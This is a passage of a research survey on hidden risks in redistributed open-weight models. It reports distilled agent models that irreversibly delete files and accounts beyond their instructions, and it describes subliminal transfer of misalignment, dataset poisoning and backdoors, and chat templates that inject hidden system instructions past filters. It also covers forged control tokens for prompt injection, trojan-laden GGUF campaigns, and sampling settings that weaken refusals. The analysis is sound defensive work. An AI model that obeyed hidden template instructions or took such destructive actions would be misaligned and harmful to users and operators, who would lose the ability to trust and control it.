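The theorem covers only one tiny training step, whereas real training takes thousands of larger ones, and moving towards the teacher's weights doesn't guarantee that a given behaviour appears. It also fits some of the experiments only loosely. For example, Egan and colleagues gave their teacher its trait through a system message, so its weights were identical to the student's. Other work they cite may describe such cases better. It found that the student's change in preference closely resembles the effect of a steering vector.

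Egan and colleagues found subliminal learning in all eight new tasks they tried, including lists of names and summaries of news stories, but its strength varied widely. Students trained on summaries from a teacher that favoured whales showed the same preference in nearly 100% of answers, while summaries from a teacher that favoured giraffes had no effect. Two other groups found that the trait can disappear when the system message differs between training and testing. A student could therefore pass a test under one system message and still show the trait under a different one.

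### Which training methods carry misalignment

Askin and colleagues made misaligned teachers from a safety-trained model, then trained students from the same model on harmless prompts. An AI judge counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored low on safety, truthfulness and helpfulness. The table shows the average percentage of misaligned answers for Llama 3.1 8B. The rate was 6.7% for the unmodified model and averaged 83.3% for the teachers.

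| Training method | Varied everyday prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 |

The researchers had filtered the teacher's answers to the everyday prompts for signs of misalignment, using a stricter standard than in the final tests. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining answers still raised the rate more than eightfold. This figure is the most relevant to shared datasets, which usually contain only text.

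On-policy distillation had a stronger effect, although the student never trained on text the teacher wrote. In a further test, the researchers removed misaligned answers from the student's own writing during training. This discarded 15–20% of the samples but did not reduce the misalignment. Filtering the text can't remove a harmful influence that comes from the teacher's scores.

The maths problems passed on much less, even though there were more than six times as many of them. A teacher's attitude can show more in advice than in the solution to an equation. But the rate with maths problems was still about four times the unmodified model's, so restricting a dataset to maths reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

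Askin and colleagues had one misaligned Qwen3-14B model score answers written by another, to separate the teacher's influence from that of the text. Students of a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring gave misaligned answers about 52% of the time, whichever model had written the text. When the teacher was misaligned on summarising sports texts, the rate was 13–16%. The teacher mostly determined where and how strongly the misalignment appeared.

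The same process can repair a model. Training misaligned students with a well-behaved teacher brought them close to the original models' rates under all three methods. Ordinary distillation should pass on much less misalignment than these experiments did, because the researchers report the best run for each method after trying several learning rates, and their teachers were far worse than any model a developer would knowingly choose.

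### Unsafe habits in software agents

Distillation can also pass on a tendency to take risky actions. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents, which are models that act through software tools. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as producing a report. They discarded every plan that contained a word associated with deletion or named a destructive tool, and trained students from the same base model on the rest.

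The researchers then gave the students 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where they could either archive or delete. The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the unmodified model. The result depended heavily on chance, with rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% across three training runs.

Part of the increase was unrelated to the teacher's habit. Students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks also chose a destructive action first in 16.4% of trials. The teachers' plans were short and went straight to one action, so students that learned this style had less chance to look around before acting. The rate was 6.9% for students of a teacher trained on the same tasks with reversible actions.

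In a second test, the agents could investigate first and then act in a simulated environment. The students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for the unmodified model and 11.2% for students of the teacher trained on reversible actions. This is stronger evidence that the habit itself was passed on, because the comparison students had learned from plans in the same style.

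An AI auditor removed only one of 1,200 plans, and the average rate afterwards was 41.8%, no lower than before. The word filter may even have contributed to the problem. It had discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the comparison teachers', so the selection of remaining tasks might have carried information. This selection can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed on in larger models, where the filter kept most of the plans.

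Some attempts to pass on a habit failed. Students did not inherit a teacher's tendency to delete only when a particular condition was met, although that teacher had learned it imperfectly. On a benchmark of realistic command-line tasks, students showed a different risky habit in 2 of 26 relevant cases, too few to distinguish from chance. When the instructions explicitly forbade destruction, students nearly always obeyed. The habit mainly changed what they did when the instructions didn't say what to avoid, so a test made up of clearly harmful requests would miss it.

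### Students with a different base model

Two of these studies suggest that the teacher and student don't always need to share a base model. Dang and colleagues also trained Qwen students on the Llama teacher's plans, and the rate of destructive first actions rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. One of the three runs ended well below the starting rate, so this is weak evidence.

Tang and Yen provide a stronger case. They trained one version of a teacher model, Qwen3-32B, to accept risks to people when avoiding them would hinder a business goal, and another version to avoid such risks. Both answered the same science and knowledge questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly. They used these answers to train three smaller student models with different bases. In the final test, each student managed an operation and had to choose between meeting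 the operation's goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm.

The Qwen 2.5 7B student avoided the harm in 59% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31% after learning from the other one. For IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, the figures were 52% and 28%. The effect was weaker with teachers based on Mistral Small, and it was almost absent in the Granite student.

These results are consistent with the earlier limit because explanations of science questions are ordinary language, where a teacher's attitude can affect word choice in ways that any model might learn. Number sequences leave far less room for this. The effect was also narrow, since the choice of teacher did not consistently change how often students refused harmful prompts from two collections.

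Part of the influence came from the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "rather". Leaving those positions out of training reduced the gap between the students from 28 to 20 percentage points for Qwen and from 23 to 10 for Granite, with no significant loss of accuracy. This defence requires access to both teachers, which someone who downloads a finished dataset doesn't have. Paraphrasing the answers with another model did not eliminate the gap. Later DPO training made all the students more cautious, but those taught by the risk-accepting teacher remained less cautious than students of the original Qwen model.

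### Finding a hidden trait in the weight updates

Most defences against subliminal learning require the developer to know which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues try to remove this requirement by comparing how several datasets from the same teacher change a student. They assume that the teacher's trait changes the student in nearly the same way with every dataset, while the changes from learning useful skills vary from task to task.

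Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes one base model separately on each dataset and records the change in its weights, Δⱼ. For any direction v in the weights, it can then measure how far each change points that way:

cⱼ = Δⱼ · v

A direction is inconsistent if this number varies greatly between datasets compared with its average:

ρ = variance(c) / mean(c)²

Suppose the updates from three datasets have values of 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 along the trait's direction and 5, 5 and 2 along the direction of a reasoning skill. Averaging gives 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so the average update points mostly towards the skill. The variances are about 0.0067 and 2. Dividing each average by the corresponding variance gives 150 for the trait and 2 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait.

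STIFLE makes this correction for all directions at once:

û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average update and S records how the updates vary around it. Under the method's assumptions, the share of û that points away from the trait is at most about the square of ρ for the trait divided by ρ for the most consistent skill. In the example, that is (0.0067/0.125)², or less than 0.3%.

The developer can then adjust how much of this direction an update Δ contains:

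θ = θ_base + Δ − α(Δ · û)û

At α = 1, the formula removes the whole component along û. Much larger values push the model far in the opposite direction along û. With α between about 5 and 8, the test model mentioned its trait animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A developer could identify the hidden trait this way without having guessed it beforehand. At still higher values, the model wrote nonsense.

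Egan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen 2.5 7B with ten tasks. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and tried to remove the trait from the student trained on the tenth. In the examples they highlight, where the trait was a preference for owls or butterflies, some value of α up to 1 removed the preference and preserved performance on the task.

The researchers tested STIFLE on animal preferences in one model, but not on misalignment or backdoors. The teacher had the same system message throughout, which favours STIFLE because it relies on consistency. STIFLE also returns the most consistent direction whether or not a trait exists, so someone has to examine what that direction does. It needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, but a person who finds a dataset on a hub may have only one.

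### Poisoned datasets

Someone other than the teacher can also add harmful examples to a dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the strength of such poisoning depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data. Researchers used to describe it by share, which suggested that large datasets were safer.

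One study trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also had little effect on the success of a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests.

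This makes spot checks less useful as datasets grow. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, someone who reads 1,000 at random has about an 8% chance of seeing none of them. If the same 250 are in a dataset of 10 million, the chance is about 98%.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour and to pretraining, so it is not a universal threshold. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened another backdoor, and they did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the safety training that developers normally add. Distillation usually takes place late in a model's development, so there may be less training after it to weaken a backdoor.

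### Limits of data screening

Screening is still worthwhile because it can find openly harmful answers and show whether a dataset contains any refusals, but it is much less reliable against data that look harmless. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that Claude, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a safety monitor and still made a small research model misaligned. A clean result from a screening model is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe if an attacker could have practised against that model or a similar one.

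*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean, contrasting data. A developer who combines several downloaded datasets therefore can't rely on safety tests of models trained on each one separately, and has to test a model trained on the final mixture.

Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both the teacher and the student behave, particularly when the right action is unclear. The teacher's faults may be easier to see in the teacher itself, where they are at full strength, than in the student. Such tests can still miss a backdoor.

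### Dataset cards and evidence from hubs

None of these studies documents a distillation dataset that someone deliberately made harmful and released, but none searched hubs for one either, so it is still unknown whether any exist. The evidence for poisoning and subliminal learning comes from experiments in which the researchers prepared the data themselves. Weak refusals have been measured in publicly available distilled models, though nothing suggests that the models' makers intended them.

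A dataset card is the publisher's description of a dataset on a hub. If it names the teacher, a developer can check whether the teacher shares a base model with the planned student and test the teacher for unsafe behaviour. Developers can do both for DeepSeek's R1 students, because DeepSeek's public documents name R1 as the source of the samples and the model card lists each student's base. None of the studies counts how many dataset cards give the same information.

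Even an accurate card may not reveal a teacher model's trait. Egan and colleagues used an ordinary public Qwen model as their teacher and gave it a trait through a system message. A card that named the model but left out the message would have been correct, but it would not have revealed the trait.

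## Chat templates and tokenizer files

Fine-tuning, merging, quantization and distillation change a model's weights. Editing a chat template changes the text the model receives, and editing a tokenizer changes the numbers that represent that text. Either edit can alter the model's behaviour without changing the published weights.

The evidence is much stronger for chat templates than for tokenizer files. Attackers have uploaded models with malicious templates to Hugging Face, and researchers have measured the effects of such templates on many models. Research on tokenizers has mostly exposed a weakness in files that developers published in good faith.

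### From a conversation to numbers

A language model can only continue a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that developers turn such a model into a chat model by training it on conversations in a fixed format, in which control tokens mark where each message begins and ends. Qwen's *Key Concepts* distinguishes control tokens, which have a special function, from regular tokens, which represent human language. The chat template has to reproduce the training format every time someone uses the model.

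Suppose a user writes "Hello assistant" and the model replies "Hello user". The program stores this as a list of two messages, each with a role (who is speaking) and content. For each message, Qwen3-8B's template writes a marker that opens the turn, the role, a line break, the content, a marker that closes the turn and another line break. The tokenizer then looks up each piece's number in its vocabulary. A discussion of the model on Hugging Face gives the numbers for this conversation.

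| Position | User's turn | Number | Model's turn | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | opening marker | 151644 | opening marker | 151644 |
| 2 | role: "user" | 872 | role: "assistant" | 77091 |
| 3 | line break | 198 | line break | 198 |
| 4 | "Hello" | 9707 | "Hello" | 9707 |
| 5 | " assistant" | 17847 | " user" | 1196 |
| 6 | closing marker | 151645 | closing marker | 151645 |
| 7 | line break | 198 | line break | 198 |

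The model receives only these 14 numbers. The vocabulary has separate entries for a word with and without a space before it, so "user" is 872 as a role and 1196 in the reply.

When the user sends another message, the program runs the template again on the whole conversation. It usually also adds the opening of a new assistant turn at the end, so that the model's next token begins a reply. Without this opening, according to Hugging Face, the model may continue the user's message instead.

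Templates can also add text that nobody in the conversation wrote. In a longer version of the same example, the Qwen template inserts an empty reasoning block (two markers separated only by line breaks) before the model's last reply but not its earlier one. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* describes how the template searches backwards for the user's latest message to decide which of the model's earlier reasoning to keep. Conditional logic is therefore normal in a template, so complexity alone is no reason for suspicion.

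People also edit templates for good reasons. In the Qwen discussion, a user proposed an addition that would help with training. The maintainers declined, partly because programs that run GGUF files might not support it, and suggested publishing the edited template as a separate file.

### Losing refusals through the wrong template

Two chat models can have the same base and still expect different control tokens. Hugging Face gives the example of two models fine-tuned from Mistral 7B and warns that using the wrong tokens would make them perform drastically worse.

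Using the wrong template can also weaken refusals. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen et al., 2026) cites an earlier study, ChatBug, which found that a model can comply with requests it would otherwise refuse when the format differs from the one used in training. This is probably because the model learned to refuse in conversations with one particular format. A user who picks the wrong template by mistake could therefore weaken the model's safeguards.

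*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) found a similar problem in methods that restore refusals after harmful fine-tuning. On Llama 2, a repair called SSRD left an attack success rate of 3.1% when it used the same template as the fine-tuning, and 46.3% when it used a different one. With RESTA, another of these methods, the rate ranged from 2.3% to 66.9% depending on the templates. The paper's own method, ROPD, kept the rate between 2.1% and 2.4% whichever template the fine-tuning had used, as long as the repair used one particular template.

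The figures show that a safety test under one template may be weak evidence of how the same model behaves under another. These models had already gone through harmful fine-tuning, so the figures don't measure how much safety a model without it would lose.

### Why a template's text carries the operator's authority

A conversation can contain a system message in addition to the user's and the assistant's messages, normally from the operator (whoever deploys the model). A shop might use it to limit an assistant to questions about its products. Developers train models to treat system messages as authoritative so that a customer can't simply cancel the shop's rules.

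A model can't verify who wrote a system message, because only the control tokens and the role mark it as one, and the template supplies both. If a third party edits the template to add a sentence to the system turn, the model treats that sentence as if the operator had written it. Fogel and colleagues point out that this kind of attack relies on the model following system messages as it was trained to, so it doesn't need to confuse the model.

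Input filters also miss the added text, because they check the user's message or a fetched document before the template adds its own sentence. The chat window doesn't show that sentence to the user either. A filter on the model's replies could still catch an openly harmful answer, but it would probably miss a wrong date. An operator could find the added sentence by logging the full text sent to the model.

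A chat template can contain a backdoor that adds text only under a chosen condition and otherwise produces exactly the same text as the original. Templates are easier to examine than altered weights because an investigator can read them and compare them with the publisher's version.

Some programs confine templates so that they can't run other code on the computer. This doesn't prevent an attack that works by adding text to the conversation, since templates normally add text.

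### Hidden instructions in 18 models

Fogel and colleagues tested backdoored templates on 18 models from seven families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Phi, GPT-OSS and Aya Expanse. The models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They changed only the templates in the GGUF files, not the weights.

Each model received 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the wording that activates the backdoor. This design separates the backdoor's effect from any effect of the wording itself. When the backdoor was active, the template gave the model a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

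Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. With only the altered template or only the activating wording, accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original on average. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Original template | Backdoor active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.6 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0 | 7.2 |
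| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90.4 | 17.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.2 | 9.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 90.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.8 | 29.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 89.8 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 93.8 | 4.6 |

The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when asked what year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States, Llama 3.1 8B normally gave the correct answer, 1884, but with the backdoor active it gave 1881 in an equally confident tone.

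Within each family, the larger models usually gave fewer correct answers when the backdoor was active. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more closely are easier to exploit, though they say they haven't established a causal link. Another possible reason is that larger models can identify the right answer more often, and so avoid it more reliably.

The inference engine, the program that loads a model and generates its replies, made little difference. The researchers repeated the test on three models with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and accuracy with the backdoor active was between 2% and 10% in every combination. This makes sense because all four engines run the template before the model.

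In other tests, the altered templates made models insert an attacker's web address in their answers and made software agents follow an attacker's instructions. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 61% of episodes with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. When the condition that activates the backdoor was absent, the rate never exceeded 0.8%.

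Defences against prompt injection barely helped. AgentDojo's own defence marks outside material so the model can recognise it as untrusted. Here the malicious instruction was in the system message, and the defence had no measurable effect. On a second benchmark, extra warnings in the prompt cut the attack success rate for the Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task.

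Fogel and colleagues don't regard Qwen3-8B's lower attack success rate as a sign of safety, because the model rarely refused the hidden instruction outright. In about 46% of the failed attacks, its written reasoning dealt only with the user's task. In another 28%, it ran out of tokens before finishing its reasoning. Running out of tokens is clearly a technical limit, but staying on the user's task is at least useful behaviour, even if an attacker might find a way around it.

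These experiments show that models follow hidden instructions from a template. Fogel and colleagues didn't try to make models answer dangerous requests this way, so the results don't show how often that would work.

### Using a template as a safeguard

An operator can also use the template to protect the model. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that remove role markers from the user's message and label it as untrusted content. They tested seven models, each from a different family, on 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless questions. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that each model refused.

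| Model | No addition | Safety system prompt | Safety template | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 29 | 39 | 29 | 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78 | 80 | 84 | 88 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84 | 87 | 93 | 92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46 | 47 | 53 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56 | 73 | 70 | 63 |
| Phi 3.1 mini | 63 | 71 | 73 | 79 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 72 | 73 | 84 | 88 |

Adding both the system prompt and the template raised the average refusal rate from 61% to 73%. Every model improved, but Llama refused less often with both than with either one alone. With only 100 jailbreaks per model, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

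The models refused at most one of the 100 harmless questions. These were simple factual questions, so the test didn't measure whether the additions would make a model refuse a medical or legal question that merely sounds dangerous. The safety template also defends only against users, not against someone who replaces the template, which anyone running a downloaded model can do.

### The search for malicious templates

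Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025 to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models at home. Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its platform. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Pillar Security, where two of the researchers work, described the attack publicly in July. The researchers' test models later passed Hugging Face's security scans.

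The data-analysis company Splunk then looked for real cases. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026, with about 219,000 files from more than 2,500 accounts. Splunk's scanner downloaded only about the first 20 MB of each file, enough to read the template without downloading gigabytes of weights.

Removing duplicates and irrelevant differences left about 1,200 distinct records, and further comparison reduced these to roughly 50 templates worth inspecting. Hodgkinson checked whether the template inside each file differed from the one shown on the hub's page. Some did, but the differences were stylistic or adapted the template to other programs. Hodgkinson concluded that malicious templates were a plausible risk that nobody appeared to be exploiting.

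Splunk's survey was large, but its filtering may have removed important templates. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories (a repository is the hub's page and folder for one model). The hub's growth over three months can't plausibly explain the gap between Splunk's 50 and this count, so Splunk must have grouped or excluded many distinct templates. Still, Splunk's finding is reasonable evidence that obvious attacks were rare or absent at the time.

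### The November 2026 campaigns

The first documented attacks of this kind on Hugging Face appeared in November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes how the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, people or automated programs had downloaded the models 2,428 times.

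One Hugging Face account targeted people who run models on their own Windows computers. Its two models contained a trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and their chat templates made the models ask the user to run a command that would start the trojan. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the trojan looked for cryptocurrency wallets and could steal passwords saved in browsers, record what the user typed and watch through the webcam.

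The other account targeted people who let AI agents run commands. It published three copies of a small Qwen model, which *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports were pitched at security users. The models' chat templates added a false system instruction telling the agent to fetch and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has established what it did.

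All five models advertised reduced refusals, which probably helped attract downloads. People who want such models often can't get them from the original developer, so they have to trust whoever modified them. An attacker can therefore openly remove a model's refusals to attract users, and hide an attack in the same model.

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories within days for breaking its content policy. By then, according to Faisal, the download counter had reached 2,807. On 29 November, Cornelißen found that a copy of one model was still available in Ollama's public model library, where it had 173 downloads. The copy's digital fingerprint matched that of the malicious file.

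Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün explains in the report that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a file several times, and many people who download a model never run it. The two models with the trojan accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Their maker uploaded them with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and did not replace the templates until 26 November. Earlier downloads contained the trojan but not the template that would lead a user to start it.

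Loading the model with the malicious template did not infect the computer, because the user still had to run the command. The attack on agents needed a model that followed the false instruction and an agent with permission to run commands. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be far below the number of downloads. Faisal is wrong to call 2,428 an upper bound, because that figure excludes later downloads and the copies on Ollama.

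These attacks don't contradict Splunk's survey, which took place about ten months earlier. They were also rare, found in about one in 45,000 of the 226,310 GGUF repositories that Faisal says were scanned. That rate is a minimum, because the scan could find only attacks it was designed to recognise and covered only models that were online that day.

The campaigns are stronger evidence of covert attacks than the studies of adapters, merges, quantization and distillation, because none of those studies documented a case on a public hub. The attackers used the models' obedience to hidden instructions to get malicious code onto computers. None of the reports describes a template in real use that made a model with working refusals answer dangerous requests.

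### Forged control tokens

An unmodified tokenizer can also weaken a model's resistance to hidden instructions. The control tokens of an open-weight model have public spellings, and a standard tokenizer converts these into the reserved numbers wherever they occur. If someone writes the closing marker from the earlier example inside a message, the Qwen tokenizer produces 151645, the same number that the template uses, so the model can't distinguish it from a real end of turn. Anyone who controls a document that the model reads could use this to present their own text as a new message or a tool result.

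Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, tested the tokenizers from 256 of the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public hub, and all 256 allowed forged control tokens. These were the repositories that had a chat template, at least one suitable control token and a tokenizer that would load without running code from the repository.

Developers can turn on a setting that is supposed to prevent this, but 56.6% of the tokenizers remained vulnerable with it on. The setting covers only tokens that the model's publisher has labeled as special, and many publishers don't label the ones that mark tool calls and reasoning. The problem remained in 85% of Qwen's tokenizers and 72% of DeepSeek's, but in none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

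Yang and colleagues propose a defence that handles the template's text and the users' text separately. If C is the set of reserved numbers and E(t) is the set of numbers that the tokenizer produces from a text t, nobody can forge a control token when

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

The defence removes the spellings of the control tokens from the tokenizer that processes messages, so no message can produce the numbers reserved for those tokens. The program inserts these numbers directly where the template requires them. If a user types a control token's spelling, the model receives it as a string of ordinary characters.

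The defence doesn't change the model, and it had little effect on accuracy, which averaged 88.9% across five models, compared with 89.1% for the standard method. On ordinary prompts, the two methods produced the same numbers. The defence also preserves messages better than filters that delete or replace role markers. When models had to copy, count or edit these markers, accuracy was 59.9% with the defence, 8.5% without any defence and at most 24.1% with a filter. The safety templates of Fogel and colleagues also delete role markers, so they might cause similar trouble for a programmer who asks about chat formats.

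Preventing forged tokens did much less to stop prompt injection than one might expect. The table shows the same injected instruction's average success rate, in percent, across the tested models when the system message described only the task.

| How the attacker presented the instruction | No defence | Markers deleted | Yang and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As plain text | 62.5 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
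| As a forged user turn | 99.9 | 74.6 | 92.8 |
| As a forged system turn | 46.9 | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| As a forged tool result | 33.1 | 34.0 | 7.4 |

The defence lowered the success rate of forged user turns by only 7.1 percentage points. Most of the attack's effect came from text that looked like the start of a new turn, even when the tokenizer treated it as ordinary characters. The defence made forged system turns more successful, because the marker's text stayed inside the user's message, where the models were more likely to obey it. The defence worked well against forged tool results, though only two of the five models had a tool role and nearly all of the improvement came from one of them, Qwen3.8-27B.

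The defence was more useful when the system message also told the model to treat the user's message as data. With this added sentence, only 4.1% of plain-text injections succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B, but 98.3% of forged user turns still did. The defence reduced the success rate of forged turns to 50.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 99.0% to 23.3% on Ministral 3 8B. The effect of the added sentence varied widely by model, and it stopped nearly every attack on Gemma 4 31B but none on GPT-OSS-20B.

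Models trained specifically to separate instructions from data resisted the attacks better, and the new defence gave them no further protection. However, that training lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 11.4 points. Yang and colleagues recommend their defence as the default, which seems sensible because it has little downside, but it only partly protects against prompt injection. It also does nothing about a malicious template, because it relies on the template to determine where control tokens belong.

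### Tampered vocabulary files

The audit by Yang and colleagues covers what outsiders can do with an ordinary tokenizer. There is much less evidence about what happens when people deliberately alter the tokenizer's files. Natanzi and Tang note that an altered tokenizer can split dangerous strings differently. They argue that a model might then fail to recognise a request it had learned to refuse, but they do not measure this in their survey.

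*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) showed that a token planted in one model's vocabulary can be inactive in that model but disrupt another model's output when a developer transfers the vocabulary to it. The paper tested this in the laboratory on 65 pairs of models.

Neither of the large searches on Hugging Face shows how often people tamper with vocabularies. Hodgkinson examined only templates, and Düzgün's findings concern malicious templates and hidden malware. Finding out would require comparing the tokenizer in each redistributed model with the original developer's, and allowing for the many harmless changes people make when they add tokens or convert a model to another format.

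## Configuration files and code that runs on loading

A chat template changes only the text a model receives, but configuration files determine how a program builds the model from its weights, how the model picks each word of a reply and, for some models, which code runs on the user's computer.

So far, researchers have measured an effect on refusals only for the settings that control how a model chooses words. The reported cases involving code put computers at risk, but none of the reports describes a model that lost its safeguards.

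### Model structure

A Llama model's config.json describes its architecture, including the number of layers and their width, the vocabulary size and the longest input the model can handle.

The program catches some mistakes in this file. If the file gives a layer width of 2,048 but the matrices in the weight files are 4,096 wide, loading fails. Other entries are constants with no counterpart in the weights, such as one that affects how the model keeps track of word positions. The program can't check these constants against anything, so a wrong value can make every answer worse without causing an error. It could also weaken refusals, but this is only inferred from how the file works.

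### Generation settings and refusals

A separate file holds the generation settings. The user's program can override the publisher's defaults, but many users never change them.

The best-known setting is the temperature, T, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. The model first computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The program then divides the scores by the temperature and converts them into probabilities:

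pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a model receives a dangerous request and can begin its reply with either "Sorry", which has a score of 4, or "Sure", which has a score of 1.

| Temperature | Probability of "Sorry" (%) | Probability of "Sure" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 95.3 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 | 88.1 | 11.9 |
| 2.0 | 81.8 | 18.2 |

The weights and the request are the same in every row, but the model is about 70 times as likely to start complying at a temperature of 2 as at 0.5. The opening matters because a model that has written "Sure" will probably go on to answer.

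A low temperature isn't always safer. It makes the higher-scoring word more likely, so if "Sure" had scored 4 and "Sorry" 1, lowering the temperature would have made the model comply more reliably.

Other settings remove unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The effect of one setting depends on the others. With a top-p of 0.95 and a temperature of 1, the model in the example always produces "Sorry", because the probability of that word exceeds 95%. At a temperature of 1.5 it no longer does, so "Sure" becomes possible again.

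In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that varying the generation settings could raise the rate of harmful answers from zero to more than 95% in a group of 11 open-weight models, including Llama 2 chat models. This figure is a worst case, because they tried many settings on each request and kept the most harmful answer. Even without a change of settings, repeated attempts make a rare failure likely. If a model complies with probability p each time, the chance that it complies at least once in n independent attempts is

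1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the 4.7% in the table, that comes to 38% for 10 attempts and 91% for 50.

Later results suggest that the effect varies by model. In the tests by Chen and colleagues described earlier, searching for harmful sampling settings made uncompressed Llama 2 fail on a quarter of harmful requests but hardly changed Gemma's failure rate.

In December 2025, Erik Larsen published a test of four newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Larsen gave each model 876 harmful requests at four temperatures with five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests got a refusal in some of the 20 runs and an answer in others. Decisions became less consistent at higher temperatures. This does not necessarily mean that the models became less safe, since a model that usually answers a request may also refuse it occasionally. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, so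 the results may not hold for much larger ones.

Testing a model with a single answer per request at a low temperature can make its refusals look more dependable than they are for someone who uses the publisher's defaults. Larsen recommends at least three answers per request, which would reveal many inconsistent refusals but few rare failures. For the model in the example, three answers at a temperature of 1 would reveal the weakness only 14% of the time, and a tester would need 62 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

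A publisher who raises the default temperature to make stories livelier could accidentally weaken refusals. Someone could also do this deliberately, but none of these studies documents a deliberate case. The user can undo the change by editing one number, which is far easier than repairing weights.

### The choice to trust remote code

Loading libraries include the code for common architectures such as Llama. If a developer invents a new architecture, the library may have no code for it, so the developer publishes Python files with the model and points to them in the configuration file. The library has to run those files to build the model.

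Hugging Face's libraries require users to permit a model's custom code through a setting called trust_remote_code, which is off by default. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reproduces the message that appears when someone tries to load such a model with the setting off. The message explains that the repository contains custom code, links to the file so the user can inspect it, and names the setting that allows it to run.

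Once the user agrees to run the model's code, it can do whatever the user's account can do, including reading saved passwords and sending them elsewhere. The user can't limit the code to building the model, except by running the whole program in an isolated environment. Many people can't judge several hundred lines of Python, so in practice they decide whether to trust the publisher.

In a model with custom code, a single line in the configuration file can determine which program runs, and that program starts before the library reads any weights. Storing the weights in the safetensors format therefore does not stop the program from running.

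Custom code could also weaken safeguards directly. It defines how a model uses its weights to compute answers, so different code can produce different behaviour from identical weights. This risk, too, is still theoretical, because the recorded attacks used custom code to gain access to the computer that loaded the model.

### A search for suspicious configuration files

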